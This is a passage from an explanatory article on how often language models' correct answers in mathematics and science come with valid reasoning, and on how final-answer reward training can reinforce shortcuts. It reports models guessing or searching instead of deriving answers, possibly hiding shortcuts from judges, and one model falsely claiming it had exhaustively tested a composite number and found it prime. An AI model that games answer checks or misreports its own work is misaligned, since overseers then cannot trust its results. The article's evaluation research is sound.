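The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms both parts of the check with the proof checker Isabelle and extends the result to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

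*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives another quick way to see that the map has no polynomial inverse. The third polynomial factorises as w = x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting it into w would give a single variable, which has degree 1. But the substitution would also turn each factor into a non-constant polynomial, so their product would have degree at least 2.

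None of this depends on how Claude found the map. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that how Claude found it was "not at all clear", and tried to reach the same map by hand. Guided by Alpöge's example, he took x + x²y + x³z as the third polynomial and assumed that the other two were linear in z. At each later stage he made the simplest choice that seemed likely to work. The last unknown, λ, had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, which gives λ = −2/3, and the result was Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled. Van den Essen had no proof in advance that his choices would work, but he didn't need one because he could check that the determinant of the finished map was constant.

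Tao explains why the map sends several points to the same place. In suitable coordinates, it multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different starting points therefore lead to the same cubic. Mathematicians learn more from this explanation than from the formulas alone, but refuting the conjecture did not require it.

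The check is conclusive about the map but is little evidence of how reliably Claude solves problems like this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". A single verified counterexample could have come from one attempt or from thousands.

The conjecture had a self-certifying answer only because it was false. It is still open in two dimensions, and if it is true there, settling it will require a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the same difficulty with tests that pose unsolved problems and ask for an object that a program can check. If no such object exists, no solver can pass. The creators of one such test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable in this sense.

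Some checks are also weaker than they look. HorizonMath, another test of this type, accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision, but treats it as a conjecture until someone proves it. This caution is justified because different numbers can agree to many digits. For example, e^(π√163) differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, but it isn't a whole number.

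### Six consecutive primes

One problem that Ren and colleagues discuss gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, and inferred that the primes must be close to it. It then tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. The six primes are 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177 and 200,183.

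Ren and colleagues call this a solution hack, which reaches the correct answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the ability the problem targets. They argue that the search replaces the problem's central step and uses none of the number theory the problem was supposed to test. They also object that the model verified "only that the discovered candidate matches the given product".

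This last objection is mistaken, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the right six. The multiplication and the primality tests prove the answer, and a reader can repeat both. Ren and colleagues themselves allow a solver to test candidates when this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, as it is here.

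Their other objections are about the solver's ability, while the defence of the solution is about the written argument, so both sides can be right. The argument is valid, but the problem may still have failed to test what its setter wanted to test. Ren and colleagues don't say what number-theoretic derivation they expected, so it is hard to say how badly it failed.

The last meaning of good reasoning is a reliable process, which neither side discusses much. Near 200,000, about one number in 12 is prime, so six consecutive primes typically span about 60. Searching around the sixth root of the product will find them, and if the range is too narrow, no product will match and the solver can widen it. The method is reliable for consecutive primes of this size, but it would be little use for a 32-digit product of two primes of very different sizes, because no root of the product would show where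 to look. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that it can factorise large numbers in general.

In a similar-looking chemistry example from the same paper, the check is not conclusive. A model asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Thallium formate, which Ren and colleagues don't mention, is closer than either, at 82%. Different salts can have similar percentages, so the solver has to exclude the others.

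Ren and colleagues also fault this solution because the model named its candidate before doing the calculation. This order is useful to know when studying how the model works, but it doesn't affect validity. An argument that ruled out every other candidate would be just as sound if it named its candidate first.

The reader has to carry out the check, or at least see it carried out. One model in the study wrote that it had tested a number exhaustively and found it prime. The AI judge accepted this, but a human expert factored the number as 23² × 1,867.

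### Routes the problem's author did not intend

Jay Pantone works in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus to study counting problems, and wrote two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 solved one, GPT-5.1 solved the other, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Epoch AI reports that the solutions were valid, but that Pantone noted numerical shortcuts in both that he hadn't intended.

A problem's author is the best authority on what it was supposed to test, and Pantone treats that as separate from whether a solution is valid. Epoch AI doesn't describe the shortcuts, so their rigor is hard to judge. For example, fitting a formula to computed terms of a sequence would be only heuristic without a theorem that those terms determine the rest. The verdict that the solutions were valid suggests they had some such justification.

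FrontierMath's rules allow shortcuts with or without a proof. Epoch AI lets models run Python code and asks them to explain their reasoning, but awards the point for the correct answer alone.

According to a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. If its results are correct and apply to the problem, an argument that cites them is valid, though it may not show the ability the author wanted to test.

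### Invalid, unintended or incomplete

The number theorist Ken Ono, another Tier 4 author, had a different reservation. Epoch AI reports that he reviewed a model's solution to his problem favourably overall but found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Gaps in the written explanation don't necessarily make the argument invalid.

Such an argument can be hard to tell from an invalid one. In another case that Ren and colleagues call a hack, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

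A sound argument can be almost that short. If a uniform rope is marked so that the pieces between marks have equal mass, the tension in each piece is proportional to the displacement from one mark to the next. No sideways force acts between the ends, so the marks are evenly spaced horizontally. The rope's weight makes the vertical displacement change by the same amount from each piece to the next, so height is a quadratic function of horizontal position, and the shape is a parabola. The model's solution was valid with gaps if its two lines contained the core of this argument, even though the answer came from memory, and invalid if they only restated the answer.

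The problem about 2^n − 7 can produce all three kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Example | Valid solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid argument | Searches up to n = 1,000 and declares the list complete | No |
| Valid argument by an unintended route | Cites Nagell's theorem when the examiner wanted a proof | Yes |
| Valid argument with gaps in the writing | For even n, writes 7 = (2^m − x)(2^m + x) and concludes that n = 4 | Yes, if the reader can easily supply the missing lines |

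Suppose annotators read 100 responses with correct answers. They find 8 invalid arguments, 10 valid ones by unintended routes, 12 valid ones with gaps, and 70 with no problems. The share of false positives is 8%. Annotators who also reject unintended routes will report 18%, and those who reject gaps as well will report 30%.

Ren and colleagues class both invalid arguments and sound ones, like the search for the six primes, as hacks. They acknowledge that a hack need not contain a mistake, and give the example of a flawless bisection, which closes in on a root by repeatedly halving an interval. The share of correct answers they class as hacks is therefore not a false-positive rate.

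## How often correct answers have come with valid solutions

Depending on the study, researchers have found valid solutions behind anywhere from none to about nine in ten of language models' correct answers. The small inspections of Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B already differed by that much, and larger studies haven't narrowed the range. There is no reason to expect a single figure, because the share of valid solutions depends on π and g, which change with the solver and the problems, and on what the checkers accept as valid.

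### Contest and olympiad answers in early 2025

The first careful checks covered models that are now well out of date. Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models trained for mathematics. Each model attempted each problem up to 256 times, a scoring model helped choose one attempt, and people read the chosen solution. A larger share of correct answers had invalid solutions on harder problem sets. On AIME problems, that share was also higher for the general-purpose models. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than a Llama model with 70 billion.

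Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large Llama model skipping more steps and making more logical errors. One of its AIME responses has seven steps with headings, including deriving and simplifying a formula, but each step only describes what a solver would do. The model then gave the correct answer, 245, without ever writing the formula down.

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, used 455 harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists for 2009 to 2023. Their seven evaluators were former national-level olympiad medallists or people who had, or were working towards, a relevant doctorate. They counted a solution as correct only if it dealt with every part of the problem and had no significant errors. By that standard, the best of the five models, DeepSeek R1, solved 3.8% of the problems.

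On problems that have a final answer, the models got between 31% and 63% of the answers right. But only 12.5% of OpenAI o1's correct answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a correct solution. None of the correct answers from DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 or o1-mini did.

These percentages probably come from very few answers. The figure for o1 could come from as few as 8 correct answers, one of them with a valid solution, and the figure for o3-mini from as few as 14, two of them with valid solutions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy is consistent with 12 correct answers out of 19, and even if none of those 12 had a valid solution, the true share could be about 20%. The low rate of correct solutions across all 455 problems is much better established.

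With so few valid solutions, nearly all the correct answers must have come from unsound work, so g was roughly 0.3 to 0.6. That is very high for olympiad problems, but many of them have answers that are easy to guess. One example in the paper asks for all functions f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it works, and stops. The answer is right, but the model has skipped the hard part, which is showing that there are no other functions. Mahdavi and colleagues found that trial and error and proof by example were more common on problems with a final answer than on those without one.

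### Inequalities that a symmetric guess can solve

Guessing works even better on inequalities. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced a test called IneqMath, with 200 new problems by IMO-level medallists. About half ask for the best constant in an inequality, and the rest ask which of six options describes the relation between two expressions. One of the practice problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real a, b and c:

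√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

A solver who sets a, b and c all equal to 1/2 gets 3/√2, or about 2.12, which is the right answer. To prove it, the solver can treat the three roots as the lengths of arrows (a, 1 − b), (b, 1 − c) and (c, 1 − a). The arrows reach the point (s, 3 − s) when laid end to end from the origin, where s = a + b + c. Their total length is at least the straight-line distance to that point, which is never less than 3/√2.

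Sheng and colleagues used four language-model judges, each checking for one kind of flaw: a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, a logical gap, an approximation where the argument needs an exact value, or a miscalculation. To pass, a solution had to have the right answer and satisfy all four judges. Across 29 models, an average of 43% of solutions had the right answer and 5% passed, so about 12% of the correct answers came with solutions that passed.

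If passing the judges counts as valid, the share of responses that pass is π, and rearranging the accuracy equation gives g:

g = (accuracy − π) / (1 − π)

| Model | Correct answer | Correct and passed | Share of correct answers that passed | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% | 0.59 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% | 0.36 |
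| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 86% | 0.01 |

o1's g was about 0.6 both on the six-option questions and on the questions that ask for a constant. On the six-option questions, a blind guess succeeds one time in six, and always choosing the most common option succeeds 26% of the time. A blind guess at a constant would almost never succeed. The number of possible answers made no visible difference to g, presumably because o1 was trying special cases rather than guessing blindly.

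The last two rows are less impressive than they look. The reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both did better when Sheng and colleagues raised the limit. At the standard limit, Gemini got only 14 of the 200 answers right, and 12 of those solutions passed. A model that reaches the limit before it answers can't produce a false positive, so its low g has little to do with careful reasoning.

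The test is also strict. The judge that looked for logical gaps rejected an average of 85% of a model's solutions, including those with wrong answers. On 80 solutions that people also marked, three of the judges agreed with the people at least 91% of the time, but the one that checked calculations agreed only 71% of the time. A solution must pass all four judges to count as valid, so any false alarm from one of them is enough to reject a valid solution.

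### Correct answers with full proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used 13 human judges instead, who had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models, with instructions on which omissions a correct proof could contain.

For 112 contest problems with final answers, the researchers kept only responses with the right answer and had the judges grade the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on the answers. But only 59.5% of o3's correct answers came with a correct proof, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8% when the proof had to be right as well. About nine in ten of Gemini's correct answers had valid proofs, whether that 8% means percentage points or a share of its score.

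These models would have ranked close together by final answers, despite a large difference in how often their solutions justified those answers.

When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers let it try again until the answer was right. Problems it rarely answered correctly therefore counted as much as problems it always answered correctly, which probably made the share of valid proofs somewhat lower than it would have been with a single attempt at each problem.

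Human judges also make mistakes. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the whole collection and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. The true shares are more likely to be a little lower than the measured ones, because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when a judge overlooked an error. If judges were equally likely to err in either direction, Gemini's true share would be slightly higher than the measured one, because a model with perfect proofs would score only 95%.

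### Problems chosen for their false positives

Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, with one response to each, and had people check the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | False positives | Share with valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 58% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 52% |

The researchers chose these problems because their small model had got the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of its correct answers was a false positive. The problems are atypical because this selection favours ones that are hard to solve properly but easy to get right by unsound means.

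The effect on the rates could be large. Suppose a strong model gives valid solutions to 80% of problems of every kind. If g is 0.02, 0.5% of its correct answers are false positives. If g is 0.5, 11% are. A collection containing only problems of the second kind would show a false positive rate more than 20 times as high as one containing only the first, even though the model reasons equally well on both.

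One of the problems is to find how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The sum of two positive numbers p and q is at least 2√(pq), with equality only when they are equal. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), whose product is 32ab. Equality requires 2a = 1 and b = 1, so the only pair is a = 1/2, b = 1. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and answered that there was only one.

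The results show that these false positives weren't limited to one small model. But the samples are small, and four out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 32%, even for problems chosen this way.

### Shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry

In the most recent of these comparisons, Ren and colleagues looked for solution hacks. Their guidelines involve checking whether a shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it avoids the ability the problem is meant to test, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

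Twenty-one annotators with doctorates in the relevant fields labelled 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for hard problems. One expert judged each solution, without knowing the results of an earlier automatic check, and later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. The rate is probably lower in ordinary responses, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

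The same three models then judged a much larger collection of solutions, flagging a solution when a majority agreed. No model judged its own solutions, so flagging one of those required both of the other models to agree. The judges didn't see the reference answer. They agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 65%. The judges missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions the experts had passed.

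Given their error rates, the judges would flag too few solutions if more than about 30% contained shortcuts, but too many if fewer did. At a true rate of 10%, they would flag 21%. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but that doesn't follow for every model.

The judges' error rates can't be the same for every group, though. If they wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions in each one, they couldn't have flagged only 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers. A separate correction, based on an earlier version of the automatic check, raised the estimates for the three models' solutions as a whole. Shortcuts may well be more common overall than the judges found, but it's unclear whether the judges overcounted or undercounted them among any one model's correct answers.

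The main collection contains 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Ren and colleagues report accuracy and an adjusted accuracy, which counts only correct answers that the judges didn't flag. They don't report g, but substituting the adjusted accuracy for π in the formula above gives an estimate.

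| Model | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Flagged share of correct answers | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 23.9% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 30.1% | 19.5% | 0.10 |
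| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 0.05 |

Unsupported attempts by GPT-4.1, the weakest model, reach the right answer about 5% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.5. Yet the judges flagged 44% of GPT-4.1's correct answers and only 21% of GPT-5.5's.

The explanation is π, which sets the odds of an unflagged solution before the answer is known. A correct answer multiplies those odds by 1/g, which is about 21 for GPT-4.1 and 6 for GPT-5.5, so it is stronger evidence when it comes from the weaker model. But GPT-4.1's odds start at about 1 to 17 and rise to only 1.3 to 1, while GPT-5.5's start at about 1 to 1.6 and rise to 3.8 to 1. If GPT-4.1's unsupported attempts had reached the correct answer as often as GPT-5.5's, nearly three-quarters of its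 correct answers would have been unsupported.

Part of the difference in g arises because GPT-5.5, the stronger model, is also better at guessing when it takes a shortcut. By Ren and colleagues' figures, only 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions ended in the right answer, while the table implies 46% for GPT-5.5.

A model's accuracy alone doesn't predict what share of its correct answers the judges flagged. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same accuracy, but the judges flagged more than twice as many of DeepSeek's correct answers. GPT-5.2 is less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, but its flagged share is slightly lower.

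Newer model versions usually took fewer shortcuts. In a separate comparison on a shared set of problems, the share of all solutions that were flagged fell from 50% for GPT-5.1 to 37% for GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% for Opus 4.7, but then rose to 35% for Opus 4.8.

### An unflagged solution can still be invalid

The judges looked for shortcuts, not honest mistakes. They left 78% of GPT-5.5's solutions unflagged, but about half of those ended in a wrong answer. The ones with wrong answers must have been invalid, except where the only error was a slip in the last line or the reference answer was faulty.

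About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions had the right answer, compared with 42% of its unflagged ones. A marker could therefore infer almost nothing from a correct answer about whether the model had taken a shortcut. A correct answer was still evidence of a valid solution, because many of the unflagged solutions contained ordinary errors that led to wrong answers.

Some unflagged solutions with correct answers will also contain errors. Ren and colleagues checked 117 such solutions with a different automatic method, which looks for mistakes in individual steps, and it reported errors in 53% of them. Many of these may be harmless or false alarms, but any serious errors would lower the share of valid solutions. The judges could also flag sound arguments that take an unintended route, such as the search for six primes, which would make the unflagged share too low. The unflagged share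 of correct answers could therefore be higher or lower than the valid share, and the estimates of g are equally rough.

### Harder problems and searchable answers

The flagged share rises steeply with difficulty. Among all solutions, whether their answers were right or wrong, it was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on HLE. The two higher figures include weak models such as GPT-4.1, but the first apparently does not. A fairer comparison uses only the newest version of each model family, and the share still rises from 2.2% on textbook problems to 16.1% on contest problems and 26.3% on HLE.

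Accuracy on the easy problems was 89%. Even if every flagged solution to those problems had the right answer, at most about 2.5% of the correct answers would have come with a flagged solution.

Factors other than difficulty also matter. PHYBench, a set of physics problems whose answers are typically formulas, is among the hardest sets in the study, but the judges flagged only 16% of its solutions, compared with 42% for HLE's mathematics questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and named objects are easier to search for and check than formulas, though they treat this as a pattern, not a proven cause.

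The kind of shortcut also varies by subject. In about two-thirds of the flagged physics solutions, the model assumed a formula it should have derived. In 60% of those in chemistry, it guessed the answer, often by recalling a compound and checking that it fitted the data. Searching and extending patterns accounted for a quarter of the flagged solutions in mathematics but were rare in the other two subjects.

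### What happened when shortcuts were forbidden

If a model takes a shortcut only for convenience, it should be able to give a proper derivation when asked. Ren and colleagues tested this with the three models that had served as judges. They compared the standard instructions with four sets that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Flagged share of correct answers | Gave up |
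|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 16% | 0% |
| Derive the answer, but search if that is the intended method | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12% | 13.1% |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Prove that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9% | 16.5% |
| Name the method first, then label each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6% | 22.5% |

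Giving the models the list of forbidden shortcuts lowered accuracy by three percentage points but left adjusted accuracy unchanged. The number of flagged correct answers fell by about half, with no net change in the number of other correct answers. The strictest instructions removed more flagged answers but also lowered adjusted accuracy by 3.4 points.

Forbidding shortcuts did not, on the whole, raise the models' adjusted accuracy. Ren and colleagues argue that it would have if the models had been able to derive the answers they reached by shortcuts. They conclude that most of the lost score never reflected an ability to solve the problems.

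This is plausible, but an average can also stay flat because two opposite changes cancel out. Some shortcuts may have become proper derivations while the models gave up on other problems they could have solved. Both seem to have happened. On contest mathematics, asking for proof that no other answer was possible raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. In physics, the strictest instructions lowered it from 26.7% to 20.9%.

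The models may also have become better at hiding shortcuts, since the researchers based the instructions and the judges on the same expert labels. But hiding shortcuts can't explain why the models gave up on up to 22.5% of the problems or why their accuracy fell.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the strictest instructions reduced g from about 0.10 to 0.03 and π only from 0.35 to 0.31. A model that gives up can't be right by luck, but few models give up unprompted. In Dekoninck and colleagues' collection, models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

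### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Problems | Who checked | Share of correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Olympiad shortlists | People | 0% to 14% |
| Sheng and colleagues | New olympiad-level inequalities | Four model judges | 4% to 86%, about 12% overall |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Contest problems | People | 60% for o3, about 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
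| Mang and colleagues | Problems on which a small model had only false positives | People | 52% to 86% |
| Ren and colleagues | Contest and HLE questions in three subjects | Three model judges, looking only for shortcuts | 56% to 92% |

The two lowest rows of results, from Mahdavi and Sheng, are surprisingly similar for the models they share. For o1, 12.5% of correct answers had accepted solutions in Mahdavi and 13% in Sheng. For o3-mini, the shares were 14.3% and 15%. The similarity is partly luck, because Mahdavi and colleagues' figures are based on perhaps eight correct answers for o1 and 14 for o3-mini. But both studies also used problems on which these models had a low π and a high g.

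Stronger solvers have a higher π, which explains much of the contrast with the later studies but not why the same model gets different results. About 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers came with valid solutions on Dekoninck and colleagues' contest problems, compared with 70% on the problems that Mang and colleagues had picked for their false positives. People checked the solutions in both studies, so the choice of problems is the most likely reason for the gap, although 27 correct answers are too few to be sure of its size.

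For o4-mini, the standard of checking probably matters more. The share of its correct answers that came with valid solutions was 24% on the inequalities and 52% on Mang and colleagues' problems, even though Mang and colleagues chose their problems to be misleading. They noticed that o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, which were hard to assess and may have raised its count of false positives. A judge whose only task is to find logical gaps would be even stricter with such solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which omissions to accept, and o4-mini did clearly better than o3 in their study.

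People can also apply the same standard inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' annotators were allowed to overlook harmless slips, but one of the paper's examples of a false positive is a solution that gives ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847. The problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

Two of GPT-5's four false positives may be similarly debatable. One problem says that the points D, E, C and F lie on a line, and all four models assumed that order without considering others. On the problem with 32ab, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering whether a denominator could be zero. A marker who forgave both omissions would count two false positives among GPT-5's 29 correct answers, or 7% instead of 14%.

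## What happens when models are trained on final answers

Many language models learn mathematics through final-answer grading. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the reference answer. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

If the training works, accuracy rises. This can happen because a larger share of the model's solutions are valid (a higher π), because a larger share of its invalid solutions reach the right answer (a higher g), or both. Suppose a model starts with π = 0.2 and g = 0.1.

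| | π | g | Accuracy | Correct answers with valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 28% | 71% |
| Only π rises | 0.50 | 0.10 | 55% | 91% |
| Both rise | 0.39 | 0.26 | 55% | 71% |
| Only g rises | 0.20 | 0.44 | 55% | 36% |

Accuracy after training is 55% in all three cases, but the share of correct answers with valid solutions could be anything from 36% to 91%.

### Filtering solutions by their answers

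A simpler way to train on final answers is to sample many solutions, discard the ones with wrong answers, and train the next model to imitate the rest. Invalid solutions with correct answers pass this filter, so the next model learns to imitate them too. The risk is greatest on hard problems. In the earlier example with a hundred attempts at each problem, keeping one solution with a correct final answer per problem produced a set in which only 28% were valid.

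In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared this kind of filtering with training on human-written solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. For the filtered version, they sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer, retrained the model and repeated this for up to five rounds. Annotators then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

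| Training | Choice among 96 attempts at test time | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Filtered by final answer | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, but filtering by answer left more flawed reasoning behind the correct answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

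The reward model in the last two rows is a second language model, trained only on final answers to predict whether a solution would end in the right one. But its predictions matched the annotators' verdicts on the steps better than they matched the answers. This makes sense if g is low, because a false step then usually leads to a wrong answer. The best prediction after a false step is therefore a wrong answer, even though a few such solutions reach the right one by luck. When Uesato and colleagues trained the model on these predictions instead of on the answers, the share of correct answers with reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to this set of problems.

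They also threw away the filtered solutions from early rounds, because many contained errors that they didn't want the model to copy.

### Why rewarding answers can favour valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only final answers improves reasoning, even though nobody checks the reasoning. Its main premise is that the probability α that a valid solution reaches the correct answer is higher than the probability g that an invalid one does. Since α is 1 minus the slip rate s, α > g is the same as g + s < 1, the condition for a correct answer to be any evidence of validity.

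They also assume that the model writes many solutions to each problem and that some answers are right and some wrong. The algorithm they analyse, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others in its group. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each solution's advantage is:

advantage = (reward − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. The algorithm makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a large group, the average reward is the accuracy:

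μ = πα + (1 − π)g

Valid solutions earn α on average and invalid ones earn g, so their average advantages are:

valid: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − π)(α − g)/σ

invalid: (g − μ)/σ = −π(α − g)/σ

If α is greater than g, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes valid reasoning more likely, so π rises.

With π = 0.2, g = 0.1 and α = 1, the average advantage is +1.60 for valid solutions and −0.40 for invalid ones. The 10% of invalid solutions that reach the right answer also get +1.60, and the other 90% get −0.62.

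### When the heuristic never fails

A method that reaches the right answer with probability r has an average advantage of (r − μ)/σ. Training therefore encourages any method that succeeds more often than the model's current average, μ, whether or not the method is valid.

Suppose that on one problem, 20% of the model's solutions are valid, 8% use an unproved heuristic that always gives the right answer, and 72% fail, so again π = 0.2 and g = 0.1. If training makes every rewarded solution more likely by the same factor until the failures disappear, 71% of the model's solutions will be valid and 29% will use the heuristic. π has risen, as the theorem predicts, but g has risen to 1 because every remaining invalid solution gets the right answer. A correct answer therefore no longer raises the odds that a solution is valid, whereas before training it multiplied them by ten. Training also stops,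 since all the rewards are now equal and every advantage is therefore zero.

Wen and colleagues expect g to fall during training as the model loses bad habits, but their theorem doesn't prove this. They acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning that leads to correct answers.

Training on varied problems helps keep invalid methods from being reinforced. Striking out shared digits would earn a reward on 16/64 but fail on 356 of the 360 fractions of that form, so training on all of them would soon eliminate the method. The inequality problems offer much less protection, because trying the symmetric case so often gives the correct answer. If training started from Grok 3 mini's results on these problems, and solutions that passed the judges counted as valid, about 92% of the rewarded solutions would be invalid, and the average advantage of invalid solutions would be only −0.04.

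The other difficult case is a problem the model almost never solves validly. With π = 0.001 and g = 0.05, the premise holds easily, but 98% of the rewarded solutions are invalid. A group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing a lucky correct answer and less than a 1% chance of containing a valid solution. Admitting defeat gets no reward, so the model does better by guessing. One model in Ren and colleagues' study of shortcuts wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it.

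The last step of the argument, from a positive advantage to a higher π, may also fail, because all of a model's solutions depend on the same parameters and making one kind more likely changes the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones can favour wrongly accepted responses even more. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while the share of false positives among correct answers rises from 30% to 45%, the share of all responses that are valid falls from 42% to 38.5%, even though the reward has gone up.

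Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record whether some of the accepted solutions are invalid. The record would be the same if they were all valid, because the same solutions would have earned the same rewards. To find out, someone has to check some of the accepted solutions by other means.

### What happened to the reasoning during training

To measure valid reasoning, Wen and colleagues use CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. If D of a model's G attempts at a problem meet this standard, the chance that K attempts drawn from them include at least one success is:

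1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, four have the right answer, and one of those four has a valid solution. Ordinary pass@5 is 98%, but CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

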